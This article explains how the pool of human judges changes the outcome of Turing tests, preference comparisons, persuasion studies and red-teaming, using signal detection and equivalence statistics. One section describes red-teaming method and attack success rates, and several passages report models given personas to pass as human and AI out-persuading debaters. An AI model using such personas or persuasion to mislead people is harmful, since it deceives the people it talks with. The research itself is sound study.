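# How the choice of human judges shapes results when AI is compared with people

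## What a human-judged comparison is and what its judges do

A human-judged comparison is a test of an AI system whose result comes from people's verdicts or reactions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by AI models and trained writers imitating the same well-known authors. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing picked the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, while college-educated general readers picked it about 57% of the time.

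The AI lost to the trained writers with one audience and beat them with another. This is an example of population-dependence, which here means that the result depends on the judge pool, the group an evaluation's judges come from. A judge is anyone whose verdict or reaction supplies the result. The comparator is the human whose performance is compared with the AI's, in this case a writer.

Such results matter because machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Checkmate determines who won a chess game, but people have to judge who did better in writing, conversation or argument, and different people may reach different verdicts.

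### Why people do the judging

Much of AI evaluation needs no human judges, because software can check a proof and an answer key can score a multiple-choice exam. Human judges are used when nobody can write a good key. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, uses human comparison as its main measure because the tasks were too complex to grade automatically. Besides correctness, the graders weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, but they still recommended using humans. The human graders, though they came from the same occupation and judged the same work, agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

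An answer key can make an AI system lose points for answering as most people do. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 paid online participants samples from nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, humour and moral permissibility. Each question had one official answer, and participants agreed with it 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was labelled unsupportive in the key, but participants rated it 69 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

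### The four formats

**The Turing test.** In the three-party test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and decides which is the human. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran the two-party version on a public website, with five minutes for each conversation. They measured the success rate, the share of games in which the interrogator decided that the witness was human. The best version of GPT-4 reached 49.7% and people reached 66%. In a later run, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

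In a two-party test, a machine's score has to be compared with the score real people get. The interrogator can call every witness human, or none, so 50% is not an obvious pass mark, and real people failed to convince interrogators about a third of the time. In a three-party test, the interrogator must choose between one human and one machine, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked as the human in half the rounds. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes three-party experiments in which interrogators chatted with both witnesses on a split screen. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular persona, and 36% of the time without the persona.

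In a blind preference comparison, a judge sees two pieces of work without labels and picks the better one. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges choose the AI's work. Chakrabarty and colleagues used excerpts of up to 450 words, shuffled the order and the left-right placement on every trial, and asked separately which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

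The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the general ones. Each ratio is the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt divided by the odds that a reader picks the human excerpt. Because readers must pick one or the other, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If p is the AI's win rate, the odds ratio equals (p / (1 − p))², and solving for p gives the 27% and 57% in the opening example. Among the trained readers, the human excerpt therefore won a little under three times as often as the AI one, not eight times as often, as a ratio of 0.13 might suggest.

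*GDPval* applies the format to spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, and it allows ties. Graders rated the work of its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases, a figure that includes ties as well as wins. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

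A preference leaderboard uses the same format, with members of the public as judges. On LMArena, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as a successful crowdsourced example, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed AI models, and the votes produce a ranking. The models are compared only with each other, so a high rank is not in itself evidence of human-level performance.

In the persuasion study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, typically six turns over 14 minutes, and they rated the stance again. The participant is the persuadee, the person whose attitude or behaviour the study tries to change, and nobody gives a verdict on the AI.

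*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion afterwards between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. A control group is used because ratings can drift between the first and second time people are asked, and because any chat might shift them a little. In the 2026 experiments, the control group talked to ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Compared with that group, elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The 4.6-point difference doesn't depend on the control group, because the same baseline is subtracted from both results, but the control group is needed to tell whether either the debaters or the AI persuaded anyone. The outcome can also be something people do, as in one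 of the 2026 experiments, which counted real donations to Save the Children.

**Red-teaming** is a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, according to the *artificial intelligence red-teaming* glossary entry from NIST, the US government's standards institute. People try to make the system fail or cause harm. NIST (2025) ran a harmless version in which testers tried to get a chatbot to reveal television plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The testers then reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and separate annotators read the conversations and marked whether the chatbot had broken its rules. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result. There is normally no human performance to compare the system with. The result describes how well the system held up against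 one set of attackers.

### Who does what

| Format | Judge | Comparator | Attacker | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party Turing test | Interrogator | Human witness, in separate games | None, though the interrogator probes | Share of games in which the interrogator calls the AI human |
| Three-party Turing test | Interrogator | Human witness, in the same game | None, though the interrogator probes | Share of games in which the interrogator picks the AI as the human |
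| Blind preference comparison | Rater or voter | Writer or other professional; none on a leaderboard | None | Win rate |
| Persuasion study | Persuadee | Human persuader, if the study has one | None | Shift in percentage points against a control |
| Red-teaming | Labeller of harm | Usually none | Tester | Attack success rate |

One person can hold two of these roles. The trained writers whom Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited were both comparators and judges, though none of them judged their own excerpts. In an earlier public game, humanornot.com, every player was both interrogator and witness. Jones and Bergen objected in 2023 that this gave players a reason to spend their two minutes trying to show they were human instead of asking questions. Red-team testers who count their own successes both elicit harmful outputs and label them.

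AI models can also fill these roles. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as interrogators alongside human ones. In red-teaming, AI models now routinely write the attacks and decide whether they worked, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). A reported attack success rate may therefore be based on a model's labels rather than a person's.

Judges are easy to confuse with comparators, the people the AI is compared with, because changing either group can change the headline result. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's lead was 8.2 points over randomly chosen online workers and 4.6 over the debaters. That difference comes from the comparators, so it doesn't show how a different set of judges, here the people being persuaded, would have responded.

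### Facts, tastes and reactions

A Turing test has a right answer, because one witness is human and the other is a machine. Researchers can therefore score interrogators for accuracy and say that one pool is better at identifying the human than another. But they usually want to know how well the machine passes, and that depends on who the interrogators are.

The choice between two literary excerpts has no right answer of that kind. The general readers agreed with one another barely more than chance would produce. Their kappa, a measure of inter-judge agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08 for writing quality, against 0.41 among the trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes. Careless clicking would also give a low kappa, but carelessness alone would leave the AI chosen about half the time, and these readers leaned towards it. A mixture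 of real preference and noise seems most likely, though the kappa doesn't show how much of each there was. A general reader who prefers the AI excerpt has not made a mistake. Giving the trained readers' verdict more weight requires an argument about what good writing is, or about whom the writing is for.

Reactions are another kind of response. A persuasion study measures how far each person's views move, and people can simply differ in that. A person's movement, or lack of it, is not an opinion about the persuader's skill, so it can't be a misjudgment of that skill.

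Many evaluations mix questions of fact with questions of taste. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on aesthetics, so a grader who checks the sums and a grader who cares about slide layout could rank the two in opposite orders. A dispute about the sums has a right answer, but judges can't always find the answer to a factual question. When NIST's annotators were asked whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they at first recorded 185 yeses, 445 noes and 111 cases of "unable to determine".

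The question judges are asked also limits what a comparison can show. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which matches or exceeds people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which shares their patterns of error and uncertainty. A Turing test rewards human-like performance. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers behind the three-party experiments, says the models succeeded because they made mistakes as a person would.

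### Expertise, incentives and susceptibility

An expert judge has a stated and relevant skill. A lay judge is chosen without regard to skill in the task or knowledge of AI. An expert's skill has to be stated because knowing a subject is different from knowing how AI behaves. Readers with a creative writing degree, for example, know prose but may not know how AI writes. In the Jones and Bergen experiment of 2023, interrogators who reported knowing more about language models were better at spotting them, while education, age and frequency of chatbot use made no detectable difference.

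Incentives cover pay, effort and stakes. A single *GDPval* comparison took a professional more than an hour. The online workers in the 2025 persuasion experiments could collect a fixed fee after two turns of conversation but stayed for seven on average, so people paid a flat fee can still take part actively. The prizes of up to £1,000 in the 2026 experiments went to the human persuaders, who were the comparators, so they don't show how hard the persuadees were thinking.

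Susceptibility is a judge's tendency to be swayed by things unrelated to what the test measures. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 of their 6,845 games because the interrogator had met an AI in each of the previous three, and players' comments suggested that such a run made them expect another AI regardless of what the witness typed. A habit of answering "human" also inflates a machine's score, and signal detection theory offers a way to separate that habit from real skill. Persuasion studies set out to measure how much judges are swayed, so there the term covers only shifts that the persuader's case did not cause, some of which the control group removes.

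### Where the judges come from

Most of the large samples come from online panels. Prolific, which recurs in this research, pays people to complete studies and lets researchers filter who takes part. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 516 college-educated readers from it. *Beyond pass or fail* recruited 1,904 people for one comparison and 1,920 for another, excluded anyone who had taken part in related earlier work, and collected one verdict from each person.

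Psychology studies traditionally recruit undergraduates. For the three-party Turing test, UC San Diego recruited its own students through SONA, a study sign-up system, and also ran a sample from Prolific. The students were not recruited for their knowledge of campus life, but they did slightly better, possibly because they could quiz one another about it.

Volunteer judges select themselves. Jones and Bergen recruited theirs through social media in 2023, and 47% of the 1,979 participants played only once. Leaderboard voters are also volunteers, as are some red-teamers. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public exercises in which ordinary people probe a system to complement the work of experts.

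Hired professionals are the most expensive judges and the fewest. The experts who wrote the *GDPval* tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues then recruited other people from each occupation to do the grading. The expert verdict in the literary study reflects the taste of 28 trained readers from leading American writing programmes.

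Red-teaming draws on nearly all of these pools. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Participants ranged from crowd workers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Their incentives included fixed pay, prize money and appeals to help make AI safe. Some exercises stated no requirement for expertise.

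## How judges' skill and bias become a score

A win rate averages over all the judges, skilled or not. In a made-up example, a machine and a person each answer a question, and judges try to pick the person's answer. The machine's fluency misleads 90% of the judges, who pick correctly only 30% of the time. The other 10% know what to look for and pick correctly 95% of the time.

The machine wins 70% of verdicts from misled judges and 5% from skilled judges. If 10% of the judges are skilled, its overall win rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5% = 63.5%. If half are skilled, its win rate is 37.5%. In general, when a share s of the judges is skilled, the win rate is 70% − 65% × s, which equals 50% when s is about 31%.

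Depending on the mix of judges, the same machine answers could beat, tie with or lose to people's answers. Recruiting 10,000 judges from the same source wouldn't reveal this, because it would only make the 63.5% estimate more precise. The mix matters this much because skilled judges pick the person 95% of the time, 65 percentage points more often than misled judges do. If skilled judges picked the person only 35% of the time, replacing every misled judge with a skilled one would move the result by at most five points.

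### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates a judge's skill from a habit of favouring one answer. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how human each text seems, and that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for human texts and one for AI texts. Sensitivity, or d' ("d prime"), measures skill as the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. At a d' of 0 the curves coincide and the judge can only guess. The criterion, which reflects the habit of favouring one answer, is how human a text has to seem before the judge calls it human.

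In a test with a single witness, judges who are equally good at telling machines from people can give a machine very different scores, depending on their criterion. A judge with a d' of 1 and a criterion halfway between the curves calls the machine human 31% of the time and real people human 69% of the time. A more trusting judge with the same d', whose criterion is one standard deviation lower, calls the machine human 69% of the time and real people human 93% of the time. A suspicious judge with the same d', whose criterion is one standard deviation higher than the first judge's, calls the machine human 7% of the time and real people human 31% of the time.

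Researchers calculate d' from two rates. If the task is to spot AI texts, the hit rate is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI. The formula is d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1).

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 paid online participants into small text-chat groups without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards the participants labelled 31.7% of their AI teammates and 27.6% of their human teammates as AI. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d', was 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. About two-thirds of the AI teammates went undetected,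 partly because participants seldom called anyone an AI.

Separating skill from bias also helps show whether training has worked. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might simply have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their d' rose by 0.36, while the shift in criterion towards "AI" was small and not statistically reliable, so most of the improvement seems to have been in skill.

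When a judge has to choose between two texts, a readiness to say "human" no longer matters, but a habit such as choosing the first text or the one on the left still can. If researchers shuffle the order, such a habit pulls the result towards 50% without favouring either AI or people.

The link between d' and accuracy in a two-choice task depends on the convention a paper uses. On the standard scale, a judge with no favourite position is right with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a percentage. The formula includes √2 because the judge compares two impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this scale. *Beyond pass or fail* calculates d' from the positions people chose without dividing by √2, so accuracy there is Φ(d'/2). A d' of 1 means 76% correct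 on the standard scale and 69% on the other.

Sensitivity can also be negative. The misled judges in the made-up pool, who are right 30% of the time, have a d' of about −0.74 on the standard scale. Laubrock points out that bias can't cause this, since a lean towards "human" applies to all texts alike and can't make the human texts seem more like AI than the AI texts do. A judge who is reliably below 50% is picking up real evidence but interpreting it the wrong way round. Reversing the misled judges' verdicts would give the right answer 70% of the time.

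### What a 50% win rate can mean

A machine that wins half its two-choice comparisons may be producing text that nobody could tell from a person's. It may also have met judges who clicked at random, or attentive judges who relied on irrelevant cues. Or it may have met skilled and misled judges whose verdicts cancelled out, as in the made-up pool with 31% skilled judges. Pooling the verdicts before calculating d' doesn't help, because in every case it comes out at 0. Other measurements can separate the four explanations:

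| Why the machine wins half the time | Result for a crude chatbot used as a control | Many verdicts from each judge | Software trained to tell the texts apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts don't differ | Loses clearly | All judges near 50% | Near 50% |
| The judges aren't trying | Wins about half | All judges near 50% | Can be far above 50% |
| The judges use irrelevant cues | Loses clearly | All judges near 50% | Far above 50% |
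| Skilled and misled judges cancel out | Usually loses | Some far above 50%, some far below | Far above 50% |

Yan and colleagues found at least part of the pattern in the third row. A statistical model using features of the dialogue, such as vocabulary and tone, identified the AI in 95.3% of groups with two humans and one AI. Participants explaining their judgments often cited signs such as quick replies and repetition. They were less likely to suspect teammates whose messages scored high on a measure of conversational language, although a high score was strongly associated with being an AI.

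The researchers looked for a hidden minority of skilled judges by calculating a d' for each person. The values clustered around zero, so the researchers concluded that everyone was about equally poor. But each participant had given only two verdicts on average, too few to distinguish an expert from a lucky guesser. Ten verdicts each would be enough to sort the hypothetical pool, because about 99% of the skilled judges would get at least eight right, compared with 0.2% of the misled ones.

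High and low accuracy can cancel out across conversations as well as across judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of transcripts from the UC San Diego three-party experiments. Human judges had been correct on 68.53% of the pairs when the AI had no persona, but on 39.85% when it had one. Their overall accuracy of 54.58% could be mistaken for weak skill in both groups.

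### When a study finds no difference

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, acknowledge that the usual standard for passing is statistically awkward. A machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick the human, but a small or careless study can produce that result even when there is a real difference to find.

In one result, undergraduates picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, Meta's language model, over the real person in 49 of 108 rounds, or 45.4%. That isn't significantly below 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%. The data are therefore consistent with a tie, but also with the model losing nearly two rounds for each one it wins.

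Power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the smallest difference a study will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times its standard error. With 108 rounds, the standard error is about 4.8 points, so that difference is about 13 points. A study of that size could easily fail to distinguish a machine's true win rate of 40% from an even 50%.

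Someone who wants to claim a tie can use an equivalence test instead. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which is about whether shrinking a model harms it, explains the method. The researchers first declare a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one for a true difference at least that large in the machine's favour and one for a difference at least that large in the person's favour. They claim equivalence only if they can reject both possibilities. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For the 108 rounds that interval is roughly 37% to 53%, so the data don't establish a tie even to within ten points. Establishing one to within five points would take about 860 rounds, assuming the true win rate is exactly 50% and the researchers want an 80% chance of success.

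Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. If they work it out from the data instead, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cautions, they have only ruled out differences larger than that margin, and smaller ones may still matter. In a very large study, by contrast, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 paired trials, therefore reports the tightest margin that its data support and leaves readers to decide whether it is tight enough.

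Equivalence tests also work with human preferences. In *TextSeal* (2026), three annotators compared each pair of texts, one with a watermark and one without, and the researchers tested for equivalence within 5%. The researchers counted ties as evidence that readers couldn't see a difference. An ordinary preference test discards ties, though they are the most relevant verdicts when the claim is that two things look the same.

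Even with a large sample and a preset margin, an equivalence test doesn't protect against inattentive judges. If they all guessed at random, the AI would win about half its rounds and easily pass. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a control. It won only 23% of its rounds, so the interrogators can't all have been guessing.

The ELIZA control also limits how many judges could have been guessing. Among the undergraduates, ELIZA won 18.3% of rounds. If attentive judges always caught it and the rest guessed at random, about 37% of verdicts were guesses, which is the most the result allows, apart from sampling error. If the same share guessed when they faced LLaMa, its win rate among attentive judges was about 43%, compared with 45.4% overall. Inattention may therefore have hidden a modest difference between LLaMa and people, but not a huge one.

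ELIZA is a weak control, however. Judges who notice that a chatbot keeps turning their words into questions may still miss the much smaller differences between a modern model and a person. GPT-4o without a persona, which won 21% of its rounds, was a more demanding check. Detecting one machine also doesn't show that a judge can detect others. Hager and colleagues found that GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was the most accurate judge of their transcripts, at 89.41%, but its accuracy was only 59.02% when the machine was ELIZA. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught ELIZA every time but got under 60% right on the models with personas.

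### Information in the text and information the judge reads

*Beyond pass or fail* aims to measure separately how much the texts reveal about their source and how much of that information judges use. If human and AI texts overlap so closely that the information isn't there, no judge can do better than chance. If the information is there but the judge misses it, a better judge might succeed. The paper calls the first case a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout.

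The researchers used answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short scene involving something like irony or deception and explain what a character means or thinks. They kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't identify the source by mistakes in reasoning. Each of 3,824 people read one story with one human answer and one AI answer. Some were asked to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task, each with AI answers from its own model. There was no conversation, and the researchers hadn't told the models to imitate people when answering, so the experiment tests how well judges recognize ordinary AI text, not text written to pass as human.

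| Judge | AI answers from | d' when asked to find the AI | d' when asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

For people who saw GPT-5's answers, these values correspond to about 65% correct when they were asked to find the AI and 55% when they were asked to find the human. There were only two answers on the page, so identifying one also identified the other. The wording of the question alone therefore seems to have changed how well people did.

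GPT-5 was right roughly 90% of the time, allowing for a cap on its d' values. Without that allowance, the values would correspond to about 85%, which is probably too low. The researchers calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, from eight verdicts, with a standard correction that keeps perfect scores from becoming infinite. With so few verdicts, the correction caps d' at about 2.56.

To find out how much information the answers contained for telling humans from AI, the researchers measured 12 features of each answer, including length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. They then trained a simple statistical model to pick the human answer in each pair from the differences in these features. It was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones, but they still differed enough for the model to distinguish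 most of them. People's results therefore mainly reflect a failure to use the information available.

The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to the judges' choices to see which features they relied on. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and human judges made good use of this difference. GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer, but denser punctuation and fewer typing errors set them apart. Human judges made little use of those features and kept giving weight to length. Judges who often used chatbots avoided this mistake when asked to find the AI, and they did better on that task. They had no clear advantage when asked to find the human.

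GPT-4 scored −1.11 because it used the right feature, length, but misinterpreted it in one of two tasks. It correctly treated length as a sign of AI when looking for the AI's answer, but also treated it as a sign of a human when looking for the human's answer.

Judges' explanations aren't a reliable guide to how they decided. GPT-5 named many of the features that predicted its choices, but it was often wrong about which choice they predicted. For instance, it described detail as a sign of AI but treated it as a sign of a human when choosing. People's explanations matched their choices better, though far from perfectly.

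The gap between the statistical model's 92.5% and people's 55% to 65% probably exaggerates how bad people are at telling the answers apart, because the model learned from labelled examples while each person had one attempt and no feedback. Since each person gave only one verdict, the results also can't show how skill varied among them. A score of 65% could mean that everyone was slightly skilled, or that 30% always knew and the rest guessed. The 92.5% is itself a minimum for how accurately the answers could be told apart from their text, since they may differ in ways that the 12 features don't capture.

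### What majority votes do

Researchers often ask several judges about the same item and take the majority verdict. If five judges are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them are right about 99.7% of the time. But if judges are usually wrong, majority voting lowers accuracy. Five independent judges who are each right 45% of the time produce a correct majority only about 41% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

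Voting therefore amplifies the judges' tendency. Human judges were right 39.85% of the time on the persona transcripts, so a panel of five such judges would be right about 31% of the time. In the made-up pool with 10% skilled judges, the machine wins 63.5% of individual verdicts but would win about 74% of votes by panels of five drawn at random. Two studies of the same machine with the same pool can therefore differ by ten points if one reports individual verdicts and the other reports panel votes.

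Adding judges improves accuracy slowly when each judge has little skill. If judges are each right 55% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of five is right only 59% of the time, and it would take about 270 judges to reach 95%.

These figures all assume that judges make mistakes independently, which isn't true of judges who share a rule of thumb. If they all take the shorter answer to be the human's, they are all wrong whenever the AI writes the shorter one. Suppose that 3 texts in every 100 fool all the judges. Then a panel of any size can be right at most 97% of the time, however skilled its members are on the other 97 texts. In the extreme case, where all the judges make exactly the same mistakes, a panel of five judges who are each right 93% of the time is also right 93% of the time.

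Shared mistakes can make a crowd less accurate than its average member. If judges are right 85% of the time on 60% of the texts, and 35% of the time on the rest because a common cue misleads them, the average judge is right 65% of the time. A very large crowd gets all of the first 60% right and all of the rest wrong, so it scores 60%. Repeated runs of one AI model are especially likely to have this problem because they share all of the model's tendencies.

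### Indistinguishable to whom

Theoretical computer scientists face a similar problem when they define randomness, and they solve it by specifying the observer. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random enough for someone calling it by eye but not for someone with sensors that measure the throw and a computer that predicts the landing. The paper applies the same idea to AI. An evaluator questions a source and accepts or rejects it as the real thing. The evaluator can't distinguish a model from the real thing if its acceptance rates for the two differ by no more than a small tolerance, ε. A claim about a model's ability then has to specify which evaluators it holds for.

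*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines a Turing test for any imitator, target and judge. The imitator passes with a given judge if that judge identifies the source correctly at most 50% + ε of the time. With ε set at ten percentage points, and using the accuracies worked out above, GPT-5's Strange Stories answers pass when the judge is the average paid reader asked to find the human. They fail when readers are asked to find the AI, and fail badly when GPT-5 is the judge.

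The two definitions give different results when judges are wrong more often than chance. A judge who is right 30% of the time is below 50% + ε, so the machine passes the test of Mitropolsky and colleagues. Murty and colleagues count a gap from chance in either direction, so under their definition the same judge does distinguish the machine from a person. Their definition suits studies of whether the texts differ, while that of Mitropolsky and colleagues suits studies of whether the machine would pass as a person.

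An older comparison likens repeated testing to an interactive proof, in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by asking questions that only someone with the claimed knowledge could keep answering correctly. Suppose someone claims that two large networks differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles its labels and asks the claimant which one it was. If the networks have the same structure, the claimant can only guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

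In *The Turing test as interactive proof*, Shieber (2007) draws an informal analogy between the interrogator and the verifier in an interactive proof. He calculates that a machine able to respond sensibly to less than half of all possible lines of questioning has only about a 1 in 500 chance of handling 75 of 100 chosen at random. Repeated questioning therefore makes a lucky pass unlikely, but only if the interrogator can recognise a poor answer. If a judge is misled, repeating the test with the same judge makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error.

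Shieber also notes that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier, because someone reading the transcript doesn't know whether the questions were unpredictable. An interrogator who keeps to subjects the machine handles well can produce an impressive conversation, which Shieber compares to a "cooked demo".

A longer test can widen the gap between judge pools, because extra time with the machine helps some judges much more than others. In experiments by Mitropolsky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 judged correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more when Gemini 3.1 Pro was imitating it. Gemini kept fooling Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, however many turns the conversation lasted.

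"The average judge cannot tell" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no judge can tell". In the made-up pool with 31% skilled judges, the first claim holds exactly because average accuracy is 50%, yet the skilled judges are right 95% of the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues define the stronger claim precisely as statistical imitation, meaning that in every possible context the imitator's responses must follow almost the same probabilities as the target's. They see no good way to test this, because there are infinitely many contexts to try.

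A single successful judge is enough to refute it, though, and software has already done so for several systems that people struggled to detect. The 12-feature model detected GPT-5's answers, the dialogue model of Yan and colleagues detected their chat agents, and GPTZero detected the persona transcripts. The first two were trained on labelled examples of the same kind, which is more help than any of the human judges received.

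## Who asks the questions in a Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote very little about who should ask the questions in his test. He predicted that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he had a jury ask the questions and said its members should not be experts on machines.

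Each juror in the 1952 version questions a single hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing worried that jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled, regardless of how well they could tell machines from people. He wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes to face a real person.

### Why ordinary judges

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) suggests two reasons why Turing chose ordinary people as judges. One is that he thought experts were biased against machines. In a 1948 report, he wrote that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it, so an expert might refuse to call a machine intelligent however well it did. The other is that he expected public opinion about thinking machines to change, and ordinary judges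 would show when it had.

The worry that experts will be biased makes most sense for the 1952 jury. In a three-party test, an interrogator who thinks no machine is intelligent still has to decide which witness is the machine, and knowing how machines behave can only help them decide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* justifies using ordinary judges differently, arguing that they won't use differences that have nothing to do with intelligence. For example, people recognise a word slightly faster after seeing a related one. An interrogator who knew the research might try to unmask a machine by timing its responses, but few ordinary interrogators would think of this.

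Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, takes the "average" interrogator to be the mean of many people's verdicts rather than a kind of person. This is compatible with reading "average" as non-expert, since a researcher can recruit non-experts and average their verdicts. But the mean depends on who is in the pool, so researchers still need to say who the judges were.

Critics have long objected that ordinary judges make the test too easy. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that a failure to find a difference is inconclusive, because the judges may not have looked hard enough or asked the right questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's justification withstands this objection only if the differences that ordinary judges miss are irrelevant to intelligence.

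Ordinary judges use cues that have little to do with intelligence, both to decide that a witness is human and to decide that it is an AI. In their 2025 experiments, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts were most often about linguistic style, such as a typing error. Some picked ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

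### Two pools and the same six systems

Jones and Bergen released these experiments as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. Interrogators had five minutes to question both witnesses and exchanged a median of eight messages.

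| AI witness | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 16.7% | 25.4% |

All six systems did better with the Prolific workers. Across all rounds combined, the students picked the real person 61% of the time and the Prolific workers 47%, a fairly large difference, though UC San Diego describes the students as slightly better judges.

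The six-point difference for GPT-4.5 with a persona could easily be chance. The 19-point difference for LLaMa with the same persona is about three times its standard error, so it probably isn't. LLaMa's widely reported 56% combines the two pools and represents neither well. Prolific workers picked LLaMa over the real person significantly more often than not, while the result among undergraduates was not significantly different from 50%.

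When the models were not given a persona, whether they passed depended on which pool the judges came from. Jones and Bergen found that neither model's win rate was significantly below 50% with Prolific workers as judges, but both were clearly below it with undergraduates. The Prolific result is only weak evidence of a tie, because GPT-4.5 played just 76 of those rounds and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 31% to 53%.

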